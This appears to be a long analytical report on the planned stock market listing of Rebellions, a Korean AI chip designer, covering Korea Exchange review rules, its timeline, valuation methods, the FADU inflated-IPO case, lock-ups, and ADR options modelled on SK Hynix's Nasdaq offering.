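The case threatens Rebellions, the alleged victim, less than it threatens Dnotitia, because a conviction would not make Rebellions liable for anything. But the exchange considers how lawsuits affect an applicant's business, so Rebellions will probably have to explain which of its products use the disputed technology and what a competitor could do with it. The answer may reassure the exchange, because Rebel100 came from Rebellions' own designs and not from Sapeon's X330. Rebellions will also have to explain how it protects its trade secrets now, since a leak like the one at Sapeon could happen again.

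The change of brokerage left KB Securities less than five months to learn about the company's accounts, contracts and plans before Rebellions intended to apply. Samsung Securities stayed on as lead, which should have limited the disruption.

### Preparing the application

A company that plans to list needs an auditor appointed by the authorities rather than one it chose. It has to request the appointment three months before its financial year ends, which for the 2026 accounts meant by the end of September. The Korea Exchange needs those accounts if the company completes its listing after they become final, usually in March, so a Rebellions listing in the second quarter of 2027 would depend on having made the request in time. The exchange's handbook describes a company that passed its review but failed to list because its offering was delayed until after that point and it had no appointed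 auditor for the new year.

Underwriters also have to tell the exchange in advance when they expect to apply. The deadline was 30 September for a Kosdaq application in November or December 2026, and 30 November for one in January or February 2027. For March or April, it is 31 January. If Rebellions began to consider Kosdaq seriously only in mid-September, it had about two weeks to meet the first deadline.

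The advance notice gives the accounting profession's supervisory body time to select some applicants at random and inspect their accounts. If an inspection is still under way when the exchange approves a company, the exchange advises the company to wait for the result before offering shares. A serious violation can lead to rejection. Rebellions' preferred shares and its merger are complicated to account for, so an inspection could take a while.

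The company also has to remove restrictions on selling its shares. Founders and investors in private companies often agree not to sell without each other's consent, and the exchange checks both the articles of association and private agreements for such terms. Rebellions has investors from several funding rounds and eight countries, so it may have to renegotiate many contracts.

Under Kosdaq rules, anyone who bought newly issued shares privately in the year before the application generally can't sell them for six months after listing, or for a year if the company uses the technology route. Venture funds and professional investors that have held their shares for less than two years have to wait only one month, and the restriction covers no more than 10 percent of the company's capital for each of the two groups.

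This would leave many Rebellions shares free to trade early. Investors in the September 2025 and March 2026 rounds own roughly a third of the company, if each round's valuation includes the new cash. If all of them qualify for the exception, the one-month restriction would cover at most 20 percent of the capital. They could sell the restricted shares after a month and, unless they agree to wait longer, the rest of their shares from the first day.

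### What the reviewers look for

After a company passes a financial test, the exchange judges whether the business can survive, whether its managers run it transparently and whether a listing would harm investors. Exchange staff study the documents, question employees and visit the company. Near the end of the review, they interview the chief executive about the reasons for listing and any unresolved problems.

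The exchange's review normally takes up to 45 business days on Kosdaq, but the exchange can extend it if it needs more information. A few large, financially strong companies get a 30-day review, but Rebellions probably doesn't qualify because of its losses. A company that fails the review has seven days to object. A higher committee then considers the objection within 15 days, and its decision is final.

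The Korea Exchange's handbook summarizes past technology reviews, which show where Rebellions is strong and where it is vulnerable. In one case, reviewers found an applicant's technology unconvincing despite good grades from outside evaluators. No external data confirmed the product's performance, the company's sales came from one-off research projects, and it had no binding contracts for its next product.

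Rebellions is in a better position but has some of the same weaknesses. ATOM has official benchmark results and runs commercial services at SK Telecom. The main performance claims for Rebel100 are the company's own, and ai& in Japan, which has the largest known plan to buy it, has committed only to a first batch of racks. An independent test and a signed order for the remaining racks before the review would address both concerns.

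In another case, reviewers were satisfied because the applicant sold to large end users as well as national research institutes. They also gave it credit for working on a technology the government considers strategically important. Rebellions could make a similar argument about domestic AI chips, but sales to customers without ties to its shareholders would strengthen its case. The exchange examines related-party transactions, so it will probably look closely at the SK companies' purchases.

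In 2023, the sales of FADU, a newly listed chip designer, turned out to have collapsed. Since reforms that year, the exchange has also required technology companies to plan how they will publish monthly sales between the review and the listing. Underwriters must also publish sales forecasts under several sets of assumptions. These rules would be useful to Rebellions' investors, because its revenue in early 2027 will depend heavily on a few Rebel100 deliveries. If Rebellions lists outside the technology route, investors should ask for the same figures.

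### From approval to the first trade

After approval, the company files a securities registration statement, which takes effect 15 days after the financial regulator accepts it, though corrections can delay the offering. After book building, the public usually has two days to subscribe, and trading begins 6 to 14 days later. The company must submit a final listing application by the day investors pay for their shares, so that the exchange can check the number of shareholders and the market value.

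Lablup's listing shows how long these steps can take. The exchange's listing committee approved the company on 30 July 2026, according to Newspim's *멜콘·래블업·엠비디, 코스닥 상장예비심사 승인* (2026). That was 70 days after Lablup applied, only slightly longer than 45 business days. Lablup used the ordinary Kosdaq route, so its review did not require technology grades, and Rebellions may not need them either. Lablup's planned first day of trading was 3 November, another 96 days after the approval.

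The table works backward from 30 June 2027, the last day of Park's target window. The faster schedule assumes that the review takes 45 business days, the underwriters file the registration statement a week after approval, and the regulator requires no corrections.

| Step | Latest date on the faster schedule | Latest date at Lablup's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to the exchange | 31 January | 30 November 2026 |
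| Application for review | Early March | 15 January |
| Approval | 7 May | 26 March |
| Registration statement | 14 May | – |
| Bids from large investors | Early June | – |
| Public subscription | 16–17 June | – |
| First trade | 30 June | 30 June |

These are Kosdaq dates, but Kospi's procedure is similar. If Rebellions applied on 31 December 2026, the last day of its target period, it could list in the first half of 2027 with about two weeks to spare at Lablup's pace, or about two months on the faster schedule. On the faster schedule, it could therefore apply about two months late and still list in that half, but it would have no time left for an extended review, an accounting inspection or a bad month in the market.

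A listing in the first quarter looks much less likely. Even on the faster schedule, Rebellions would have had to apply by about the start of December to begin trading by 31 March.

Applying too early could also leave recent revenue out of the initial application. An applicant whose 2026 accounts are not ready can apply with its 2025 accounts and a half-year report, then submit the full-year figures when they are final. If Rebel100 deliveries began late in 2026, the half-year report would not include them, and reviewers would see the new revenue only when the audited accounts arrived, perhaps near the end of the review.

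After approval, Rebellions would normally have six months to list, and it could ask for an extension. If the review ended in March and the market was weak, the company could wait until September, although it would then miss its own target.

### Whether Rebellions has applied

No application had been announced by 5 December 2026, so Rebellions probably had not yet applied for the preliminary review. ETNews reported in July that the company planned to request the review by the end of the year, whereas Park promised only to have the paperwork ready by then.

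The lack of news suggests that Rebellions has not yet applied, because the exchange publishes applications quickly. Newspim's *한국거래소, 넥스아이·아델·제논 코스닥 상장예심 접수* (2026) named three companies on 27 July that had applied to Kosdaq on 21 and 23 July. An application from Rebellions would attract far more attention, and the announcement would show which market it had chosen.

A deal with Nvidia could still change the plan. According to Edaily, Bloomberg reported in August that Nvidia and Rebellions were in early talks about working together, an investment or an acquisition. The memorandum the two companies signed with SK Telecom in November covers technical cooperation, not a purchase of shares. An acquisition would almost certainly end the plan to list. An investment might support a higher offer price, but negotiations could delay the application. Nvidia might also have to keep any newly issued shares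 for at least six months after the listing.

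## Setting a price the public market will accept

Even if the Korea Exchange approves the listing, Rebellions still has to set a price that public investors will pay. In March 2026 private investors valued the company at about 106 times its 2025 revenue, a valuation public investors may not accept. *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference chips* (Wang, 2026) describes the listing as a test of whether enthusiasm for inference chips extends beyond private funding rounds.

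### What the price-to-sales ratios show

The price-to-sales ratio is a company's total value divided by its annual revenue. Investors use it for loss-making companies because these have no current profits on which to base a valuation. The table uses the valuations and revenue that ETNews published in July 2026, and the top of Rebellions' range is the March figure.

| Company | Valuation | 2025 revenue | Price-to-sales ratio | Planned listing |
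|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | 3 to 3.4 trillion won | 32 billion won | 94 to 106 | First half of 2027 |
| FuriosaAI | 3.4 trillion won | 5.7 billion won | 596 | Second half of 2028 |
| DeepX | 2.85 trillion won | 3.3 billion won | 864 | 2027 or 2028 |

Rebellions looks cheap beside its Korean rivals, but price-to-revenue ratios are unstable when revenues are this small. One extra order of 5.7 billion won would have halved FuriosaAI's ratio. FuriosaAI also began mass-producing its main chip, Renegade, only in January 2026, according to *글로벌 AI기업 'IPO 몸값' 하락... 국내 AI기업 복잡해진 상장 셈법* (장, 2026), so its 2025 sales are weak evidence of demand for that chip. The ratio also ignores profit margins and cash. Excluding the 640 billion won that Rebellions raised in March, investors valued the business at 2.76 trillion won, or 86 times its revenue.

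If a mature chip company keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit and investors pay 25 times profit, the company is worth five times its revenue. On those assumptions, Rebellions would need annual revenue of 680 billion won to justify a valuation of 3.4 trillion won. That is 21 times its 2025 revenue.

AI companies with more revenue have much lower ratios. 장 reports that the expected value of Anthropic, the American AI developer, fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion at an investor presentation in October. Its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from more than 100 percent to 45 percent in the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.8 billion, though it had made an adjusted operating profit for the second quarter in a row. The lower value is about 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. Wrtn, a Korean AI services company, raised money in August at a valuation of at least 1 trillion won,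 or 21 times its 2025 revenue. Rebellions would need about 155 billion won of revenue to bring its ratio down to 22. At the server price assumed earlier, revenue from all 100 racks that ai& plans to install, added to Rebellions' 2025 sales, would nearly reach that amount.

FuriosaAI and DeepX are waiting to list because, as ETNews explains, a company that lists before proving its production, customers and finances may not match its private valuation in the offering. FuriosaAI can afford to wait. Its operating loss in 2025 was 62.5 billion won, so the roughly 800 billion won it set out to raise in 2026 would cover more than 12 years of losses at that rate, though mass production will raise its spending. It also has customers whose orders could grow in the meantime, including Samsung SDS and LG AI Research, according to 최 (2026), in *정부 'AI 국가대표' 키운다...국민성장펀드, 퓨리오사AI에 8000억 베팅*.

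DeepX wants to increase sales and break even before it starts the listing process. In April, S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *DeepX considers public listing in South Korea, secondary listing in US* reported that the company would choose its banks after its funding round. An ETNews editorial, *AI반도체 3총사, 늦더라도 크게 가야* (2026), praised all three companies for putting substance ahead of speed. Rebellions has the most revenue of the three, which is a good reason for it to list first, but its ratio is still high enough that the same argument applies.

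### How underwriters price a company without profits

Underwriters can value a profitable company by multiplying its latest annual profit by the price-to-earnings ratio (P/E) of similar listed companies. Rebellions will probably have no profit, so its underwriters will have to forecast one. In Korea, underwriters usually forecast net profit two or three years ahead and discount it to its present value. They multiply the result by the same P/E, then take off a percentage so that investors in the offering pay less than the estimated value.

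Duksan Nepcore, a Korean maker of navigation and anti-jamming equipment, used this method for its planned Kosdaq listing. According to Shin Ha-yeon (2026), its valuation relied on a forecast net profit of 16.16 billion won in 2028 and a discount rate of 15 percent. The peer group included major defense contractors such as Hanwha Aerospace, and critics objected to both that choice and a P/E of around 50.

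Rebellions will face similar questions about its peers because the Korean market has no obvious equivalent. Its underwriters may look abroad, as those of the chip design-services company Gaonchips did in 2022. Gaonchips had annual revenue of 32.2 billion won, almost the same as Rebellions in 2025. It compared itself with two Taiwanese companies, one with 20 times its sales, according to Hyungsoo Park's *Gaon Chips Calculates Fair Value*. A large, established company's price-to-earnings ratio reflects profits that investors already trust, so applying it to a startup's forecast earnings makes the startup look safer than it is.

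The following example shows how the method could work for Rebellions in mid-2027. Every input is an assumption.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast revenue in 2029 | 1 trillion won | 1 trillion won |
| Gross profit | 40 percent of revenue | 400 billion won |
| Net profit | 200 billion won of operating costs, no tax | 200 billion won |
| Present value of that profit | 20 percent a year for two years | 139 billion won |
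| Value before the final discount | Peer P/E of 30 | 4.17 trillion won |
| Value at the offer price | 25 percent discount | 3.13 trillion won |

So even a value slightly below the March figure requires revenue to grow 31-fold in four years. Even with that growth, if Rebellions kept only 30 percent of revenue as gross profit, its net profit would be 100 billion won and its value would halve to 1.56 trillion won.

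If the whole forecast slips by a year, the underwriters could move the valuation year to 2030. They would then discount the same profit for one more year, and the value would fall by 17 percent, to 2.6 trillion won. But investors may not accept a forecast that is further away. If the underwriters have to keep 2029, they must use the profit originally expected in 2028. Assuming that was 60 billion won, the value would fall by 70 percent, to 938 billion won, which is too low for Kospi's test based on value alone. A delay of this length is plausible because Rebellions missed its July production target for Rebel100.

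Earnings forecasts in Korean offerings have been unreliable. The Financial Supervisory Service examined 105 Kosdaq companies that had used estimated earnings to set their offer prices. Fewer than 6 percent achieved those estimates in the year they listed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FSS: Less Than 6% of KOSDAQ Firms Achieved Estimated Earnings After Listing*. Results for 2029, two years after Rebellions plans to list, are much harder to predict.

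### The FADU case

FADU, a Korean company that designs controllers for data-center solid-state drives, is the main reason investors distrust such forecasts. Like Rebellions, it was a fabless unicorn with well-known customers. It had revenue of more than 50 billion won in 2022 and applied for its listing review in March 2023 with an AA technology grade, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Fabless Unicorn' Padu Applies for Preliminary Listing Review*.

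Fadu offered 6.25 million new shares at 26,000 to 31,000 won each and set the final price at 31,000 won. It raised about 193.7 billion won at a valuation of 1.5 trillion won and began trading on 7 August 2023. The offering drew 276,692 investors, according to Anna Park's *Underwriters face class action suit over fraudulent IPO of Fadu* (2023). The prospectus forecast that revenue would double in 2023 and then grow fivefold by 2025.

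| Year | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 120.3 billion won | About 23 billion won | 19% |
| 2024 | 371.5 billion won | 43.5 billion won | 12% |
| 2025 | 619.5 billion won | About 94 billion won | 15% |

The actual figures for 2023 and 2025 are converted from dollar amounts in Multiples.vc's *Fadu Valuation Multiples*, and the 2024 figure comes from 비즈한국's *Fadu Clears Delisting Hurdle* (2026).

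The quarterly figures were even more damaging. FADU sold 17.6 billion won of products in the first quarter of 2023 but only 59 million won in the second. That quarter ended on 30 June, and the underwriters took bids from large investors on 24 and 25 July, so sales had already collapsed when investors set the price. The public found out in November, when FADU published third-quarter revenue of about 300 million won, and the shares fell 45 percent in three days.

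FADU said its customers had unexpectedly suspended orders because of a long slump in the memory market, according to Bae (2023), in *Disgruntled investors accuse Fadu of blowing smoke*. But The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Sends 'Inflated IPO' Controversy Case to Prosecutors* reports that the Financial Supervisory Service found managers had expected a steep decline since late 2022, hidden it while raising private money in February 2023, and sold some of their own shares at a profit. In December 2024 the regulator referred FADU, its lead underwriter NH Investment & Securities and an NH employee to prosecutors.

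On 18 December 2025, prosecutors indicted FADU and three executives. They allege that customers including SK Hynix and SpaceX notified FADU that they were reducing or suspending orders, and that FADU concealed this from the exchange and investors. The prosecutors cleared the underwriter's employees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Executives of Semiconductor Firm Face Trial Over "Pumped-Up IPO" Allegations*. Shareholders have separately sued FADU and NH for damages.

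The defendants deny the charges. According to Financial News' *Fadu executives accused of "inflated IPO" deny charges* (2026), their lawyer argued in March that FADU had listed on the strength of its technology, so its 2023 sales did not affect the listing. The lawyer also said the company had expected a recovery in the second half and estimated its revenue conservatively. The technology argument may be relevant to whether the exchange would have admitted FADU, but it is a weak defence of the price, since investors were paying for the forecast revenue. At the first trial hearing on 18 June 2026, the executives again blamed the downturn, according to Newspim.

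The exchange suspended FADU's shares the day after the indictment and considered delisting the company. It decided not to, citing FADU's finances and its efforts to make management more transparent, and trading resumed on 3 February 2026. FADU reported 67.3 billion won of new orders in January alone, as demand for its products arrived about two years late. By 4 February its shares had passed the offer price, so IPO investors who had held on were in profit, though those who sold in the November 2023 crash had lost heavily.

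FADU was an extreme case, but other newly listed companies also fell far behind their sales forecasts. The Asia Business Daily's *Analysis of Cumulative Sales Compared to Estimates* covered 20 companies that listed through the special routes in 2023. After three quarters, only four had reached half of their full-year forecast, and three biotech companies had done worse than FADU.

Regulators have responded by requiring more disclosure and raising the penalties for hiding bad news. Besides the monthly sales figures introduced after the scandal, the Financial Supervisory Service now wants companies to state in their business reports how far results are likely to deviate from the forecasts used to set the offer price. It has also given underwriters a checklist of six recurring forecasting errors. Since July 2026, a single serious and deliberate disclosure violation can put a company on either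 Kospi or Kosdaq at risk of delisting, according to Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2026).

By early July, the regulator had also demanded corrections to 17 of the 42 registration statements that listed Kosdaq companies had filed in 2026 to sell new shares, as Shin Ha-yeon (2026) reports in *Four out of 10 KOSDAQ Share Issuance Prospectuses Require Corrections*. Some of those companies had to postpone their share sales. The regulator is unlikely to be more lenient with a first offering that depends on a profit forecast for 2029.

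Rebellions should publish its sales up to the last possible month before pricing and, ideally, any change in its main customers' orders. Its largest potential orders, from SK Telecom and ai&, are still uncertain, so its forecast could change a lot between the application and the offering.

### How other AI chip companies fared

Rebellions' ratio of 106 has precedent in a public offering. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU designer, listed in Shanghai in December 2025 at about 122 times its 2024 revenue, and its shares closed their first day at more than five times the offer price. MetaX, another Chinese GPU company, listed there later that month at about 56 times revenue and closed at almost eight times its offer price. Biren, a third Chinese GPU company, rose 76 percent on its first day in Hong Kong in January 2026.

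These listings show that investors will sometimes pay such prices, but they are poor guides to what Rebellions could get in Korea. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese customers have a strong reason to buy from local suppliers. In Korea, Rebellions competes with Nvidia directly, and SK Telecom plans to use both companies' chips in the same data centers. Moore Threads also sold more in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2024, so the ratio based on 2024 revenue makes its shares look more expensive than they were. The huge first-day gains suggest that the offer prices were set low and few shares were available, so the gains are weak evidence of what the companies were worth.

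Cerebras, an American company that also promotes its chips for fast inference, has products closer to those of Rebellions. When it first filed to list in 2024, it disclosed that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that was also an investor, had provided 87 percent of its revenue in the first half of that year. An American national security review of G42's stake held up the offering, and Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately. Cerebras was much larger than Rebellions, with $136 million of revenue in the first half of 2024, but if SK Telecom provides most of Rebellions' 2026 revenue, investors will ask the same questions about relying on a customer that is also a shareholder.

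FADU, another Korean company, went public at no more than 30 times its previous year's revenue, less than a third of Rebellions' ratio. Multiples.vc lists FADU's market value at $1.7 billion and its revenue over the latest 12 months at $246 million, a ratio of about 7. FADU sells a different and more established product, so AI chips may deserve a higher ratio. At 7 times revenue, however, Rebellions would need almost 490 billion won of sales to be worth 3.4 trillion won.

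### Dilution and lock-ups

Selling new shares dilutes the existing ones. A lower offer price increases the dilution because the company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. The conversion terms of Rebellions' preferred shares could add to the dilution.

The following example assumes Rebellions has 100 million shares, worth 34,000 won each at the March valuation, and wants to raise 378 billion won. It also assumes that every investor in the March round is fully protected against a lower price.

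| | Offer price of 34,000 won | Offer price of 26,000 won |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold | 11.1 million | 14.5 million |
| Extra shares for March investors | None | 5.8 million |
| Total shares after the offering | 111.1 million | 120.3 million |
| Total value of the company | 3.78 trillion won | 3.13 trillion won |
| Stake of a founder with 10 million shares | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| Value of that stake | 340 billion won | 260 billion won |

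The right-hand column uses the value from the earlier pricing example. At a headline value of 3.13 trillion won, the share price would be 24 percent lower than in March, even though the total is close to 3.4 trillion, because the total includes the new money and the extra shares. Investors in the September 2025 round would still make a small profit, since they paid about 24,600 won a share on the same basis. Founders and other holders of ordinary shares would bear most of the loss, so the company's owners may disagree about which price is acceptable.

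A lock-up is a period in which a shareholder may not sell. Buyers need to know when each one ends, because a large holder's sales can push the price down. If Rebellions lists on Kosdaq, investors from the last two private rounds could sell about 13 million of the example's 100 million shares on the first day and another 20 million a month later. Those 33 million or so shares are more than twice the number in the offering, even at the lower price. Not everyone would sell, but the possibility could make buyers cautious.

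Rebellions can reduce this risk by persuading its backers to accept longer lock-ups, and its underwriters can favor buyers who promise to hold their shares. Korea began giving such institutions priority in 2025. Of 23 new listings since then, 13 attracted commitments covering more than 40 percent of the institutions' shares and seven attracted less than 20 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily. Shares in three companies fell below their offer price within 15 days, and all three companies had low commitments. The promises may not have caused the difference, since institutions commit more readily to offerings they already like. But individual investors can still use the percentage to judge how confident institutions were at the offer price.

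### The market at the end of 2026

Several companies that build or run AI data centers had trouble listing in the autumn. *Data center companies delay IPOs amid growing public opposition*, a September report citing The New York Times, described the first delays. Holloway (2026) reported in *Nvidia-Backed Firmus Confirms IPO Withdrawal After Weak Demand* that Firmus withdrew what would have been Australia's second-largest listing in October because of weak demand and volatile markets.

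Two more planned offerings ran into difficulty in November. Microsoft reportedly decided not to use an option to lease more capacity at a Texas data center from Nscale, a British company, which cast doubt on the company's offering (Lee, 2026, *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*). On 20 November, 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划* reported that DayOne, a Singapore data center operator, had paused an American offering of up to $5 billion. Investors doubted that valuations of AI infrastructure companies could last. DayOne had filed only in October and might still list in 2027.

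Unlike Nscale, Rebellions doesn't own data centers, so it needs less capital and faces no local opposition to new buildings. But data center operators buy AI chips, and those that can't raise money will buy fewer. Nscale's difficulty also shows how investors react when a large customer declines to expand. Rebellions faces the same risk with ai&'s planned expansion.

The Korean market also showed signs of caution. 유진투자증권 (2026), a Korean brokerage, counted 21 listings in the first five months of the year. Three were in May, far below the usual number for that month. By one of the two counts it cites, private investments rose to 134 in May, the most of any month that year, so startups were finding it easier to raise money privately than to list. In October 장 wrote that Korean AI companies would have to prove they could make money to get high valuations. The doubts about Rebellions and FuriosaAI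 that Edaily reported in late November were consistent with this caution.

A listing in June 2027 would come more than six months after these reports, and sentiment can change by then. The most useful signs before the listing will be whether DayOne and similar companies return to the market, and at what price.

### Listing in 2027 or waiting

Keeping to its schedule would have some advantages for Rebellions. FuriosaAI doesn't expect to list until the second half of 2028, so for more than a year Rebellions could be the only listed Korean company focused on data center AI chips, leaving investors who want such a stock few alternatives. A listing would also lead preferred shareholders to convert, which would remove their claims to cash. If Rebellions waited, Rebel100 would be harder to promote as Nvidia's newer chips spread, and the market could get worse, making a mediocre price in 2027 look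 good in hindsight.

The argument for waiting is that Rebellions could show investors results instead of forecasts. In the pricing example, if the company stayed on schedule for a year, its value would rise 20 percent, from 3.13 to 3.75 trillion won, because the 2029 profit would be a year closer. That gain of about 620 billion won is more than double the 300 billion won Rebellions would spend in a year at the higher rate assumed earlier. Investors might also lower the discount rate once they had seen Rebel100 sales. But if the forecast slipped during that year, Rebellions would have spent the money for a smaller gain.

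If a company lists early without needing cash, buyers may wonder whether its managers doubt their own forecast, since managers who are sure of theirs have the most to gain from waiting. Rebellions could reassure buyers by selling only the minimum number of shares and asking its founders and main backers to accept long lock-ups, so that they keep most of their money in the company until the sales figures come in.

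Within Park's window, the second quarter looks clearly better than the first. If Rebellions files its registration statement in mid-May, investors could see audited 2026 results and first-quarter 2027 sales before they bid. That quarter would probably be the first full one of Rebel100 deliveries, if the chip shipped in late 2026. Investors could check the forecast against those sales and would have a warning if they were weak, which FADU's shareholders never had.

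## Reaching US investors after a Korean listing

After a Korean listing, US investors could buy Rebellions' shares on the Korea Exchange, but they would have to trade in won, through a broker with access to that market, and at night New York time. American depositary receipts (ADRs), the route Park has mentioned, would let them buy in dollars during the US trading day.

### How an ADR works

To create American depositary receipts (ADRs), the company or a shareholder deposits shares with a custodian in Korea, which holds them for a US depositary bank. The bank issues receipts against the shares, and the owner of the receipts can sell them in the United States. The bank also passes on dividends and charges holders a fee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* gives an example of $20 to $50 for 1,000 ADRs.

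Holders can also turn ADRs back into shares. Under US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Form F-6* (1983), they can do this at any time, subject only to short administrative delays, fees and legal restrictions. Converting shares into ADRs is harder because the company can limit how many shares can back ADRs. 赵's *美股溢价飞天！海力士的“美股-韩股”套利交易最早要到7月29日，且散户无法参与* reports the Korea Securities Depository's example of a company with a limit of 1 million shares. If 900,000 already back ADRs, investors can convert only 100,000 more.

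Suppose Rebellions' shares trade at 30,000 won, a dollar costs 1,500 won and each ADR represents two shares. Two shares cost 60,000 won, or $40, so the ADR should also cost about $40. If US buyers push it to $46, a 15 percent premium, a trader can buy two shares in Korea for $40, deposit them and sell the new ADR for $46, making $6 before costs. This trading, called arbitrage, raises the Korean price and lowers the ADR price until the gap no longer covers the costs. If the ADR falls to $36 instead, a trader can buy it, withdraw the two shares and sell them in Korea for $40.

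Once the conversion limit is full, traders can't create new ADRs, so a premium can last for months. Smaller gaps also appear because the two markets open at different times. If the won weakens to 1,600 per dollar overnight, two shares at the last Korean price are worth $37.50, so the ADR may fall before the Seoul market opens.

### Listing existing shares or raising money

ADR programs have three levels. Levels 1 and 2 only create a US market for existing shares, while Level 3 lets the company raise money by selling new ones. The table is based on the SEC's bulletin and *ADR Program Levels* (2025), a guide by the law firm Cooley. The table's last row simplifies US law.

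| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ADRs trade | Over the counter | US exchange | US exchange |
| New money for the company | No | No | Yes |
| SEC registration | Form F-6 | Forms F-6 and 20-F | Forms F-6 and F-1 |
| Accounting | Home-country standards | US or international standards | US or international standards |
| Continuing disclosure | Home-country reports, in English online | Annual report to the SEC, plus important Korean disclosures | Same as Level 2 |
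| Liability for false statements | Mainly fraud | Fraud and false SEC filings | Also errors in the offering documents, without proof of intent |

Accounting would be one of the easier steps for Rebellions, because the K-IFRS accounts it needs for a Korean listing are close to what the SEC accepts. Auditors would also have to check its accounts under US auditing rules, possibly including those for years before the Korean listing.

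After a US listing, a foreign company has lighter ongoing duties than an American one. According to SK Hynix's *Prospectus* (2026), it has four months after its financial year ends to file its annual report and doesn't have to file US-style quarterly reports. From the second annual report, its managers must assess whether its financial controls work, which would be a substantial job for Rebellions while it is trying to double in size.

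The biggest difference between the levels is liability. Form F-6 describes the deposit arrangement and, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out, gives no information about the foreign company except its name. Form F-1 describes the whole business. If it contains a serious misstatement, investors can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and can also sue its directors and underwriters.

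Rebellions' Korean offering will probably depend on a profit forecast for 2029. US offering documents seldom include such forecasts, and US legal protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover a company's first US offering. If Rebellions' sales collapsed as FADU's did, it could face lawsuits in both countries.

### The SK Hynix offering

SK Hynix, the company Park named as a model, set up a Level 3 ADR program in which ten ADRs represent one share and Citi is the depositary bank (Citi, 2026). It submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement to the SEC on 24 March 2026, The Korea Times reported, and began trading on Nasdaq 108 days later, on 10 July. Nam (2026) reported that it amended the statement shortly before the offering to add its litigation risks. Rebellions would presumably have to describe the Dnotitia case in its own registration statement.

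SK Hynix offered 17.79 million new shares, about 2.5 percent of its total. It first planned to raise 45.45 trillion won but cut the target to 43.14 trillion four days before listing because its Seoul share price had fallen, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix lowers Nasdaq ADR offering to $28 bil* (2026). The final price of $149 per ADR brought in $26.5 billion, or about 40 trillion won, in what The Korea Times' *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026) called the world's second-largest equity offering after SpaceX's. The number of shares stayed the same throughout, so the company raised less as the price fell.

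Investors asked for more than seven times the ADRs SK Hynix offered, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chip titan SK hynix raises $26.5 bln in blockbuster US listing*, and three investment firms had indicated interest in up to $7 billion worth. SK Hynix priced the ADRs about 3 percent above its Seoul share price, although companies usually sell new shares at a discount.

The gap soon grew. On the first day the ADRs closed at $168.01, so ten cost about 2.53 million won, compared with 2.18 million won for one share in Seoul. 노 (2026), in *美 50% 비싼 SK하이닉스···ADR 프리미엄 언제까지*, put the premium at 15.9 percent. It reached 51 percent on 14 July, then fell to about 20 percent by the end of the month. UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers* lists the ADR at $126.79 on 29 July, 15 percent below the offer price, and at $188.86 on 21 September. By 10 November the premium was back to about 49 percent,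 according to 이데일리's *SK하이닉스 ADR 美서 49% 비싼데…본주 바꿔 팔 수 없는 이유* (2026).

Conversions opened on 29 July but couldn't close the price gap, because SK Hynix had limited them to 2.5 percent of its shares and the offering had used the whole limit. The head of the Korea Securities Depository said investors could create new ADRs only if existing holders first turned theirs back into shares, as 金融界's *套利者梦碎！SK海力士美股溢价居高不下，2.5%转换红线成“拦路虎”* (2026) reports. Few holders had reason to do that while ADRs were so much more expensive than the shares.

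In July, *SK hynix ADRs to follow Seoul-listed shares as premium narrows* (Lee, 2026) quoted an analyst who argued that the premium couldn't widen indefinitely, because global investors would buy the cheaper Seoul shares. That buying should eventually limit the gap, but it is a much weaker force than arbitrage. Four months later the premium was more than twice the 19 percent Lee had reported. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which also restricts conversions, has had an average premium of 12.6 percent over the past five years. An analyst told Financial News (2026) that TSMC helped moderate its premium by gradually raising the share of its stock held as ADRs from 2.9 to 20.5 percent. SK Hynix has registered enough ADRs with the SEC to do the same, up to about 25 percent of its shares.

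The premium is also an unreliable measure of what Americans think the company is worth. *Koreans can buy SK hynix shares at home* (Lee, 2026) reports that Korean investors bought a net $675.5 million of the ADRs in about two weeks, although they could buy the company's shares for less at home and usually pay less tax on the gains. Some were betting on short-term price swings.

Shareholders in Seoul gained much less. HSBC analysts had estimated that the ADRs could raise SK Hynix's valuation by as much as 20 percent, Fortune reported, but the Seoul shares fell from 2.19 million won on the day the ADRs were priced to the 1.7 million range by late July. Fears that the AI boom was peaking probably explain much of the fall, so it doesn't prove that the listing hurt the Seoul shares. Still, it shows that a high price in New York need not lift the price in Seoul when few investors can convert between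 ADRs and Seoul shares.

### What Rebellions lacks

At the offer price, SK Hynix was worth about $1.09 trillion, more than 400 times Rebellions' March valuation. Selling 2.5 percent of Rebellions at its March valuation would raise only 85 billion won, or about $57 million. With so few ADRs on the market, large funds would struggle to buy or sell them without moving the price. SK Hynix could join the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2027, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its ADRs. Rebellions would be far too small to join, because the index consists of the 30 largest US-listed chip companies.

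SK Hynix also had profits that investors could value. It earned 42.9 trillion won in 2025 on revenue of 97.1 trillion, and nearly as much in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Its revenue about every three hours equaled Rebellions' for all of 2025. Investors who doubted SK Hynix's growth could still compare its current earnings with those of Micron, its American rival, while investors in Rebellions would have to rely on a forecast.

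Rebellions also does not have much of a following abroad. Foreign investors had followed SK Hynix for years as a listed company and a supplier to Nvidia. Rebellions has foreign shareholders, including Arm and two Silicon Valley venture firms, but they bought privately and may want to sell after a listing. Public investors would need time to get to know the company.

Rebellions could allow more conversions than SK Hynix, which limited its offering partly because Korean law requires SK Square, its largest shareholder, to keep at least 20 percent of the company. Rebellions has no such parent. Converting existing shares does not dilute shareholders, and a generous limit would keep the Korean and US share prices closer together.

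### A US listing alone, or Korea only

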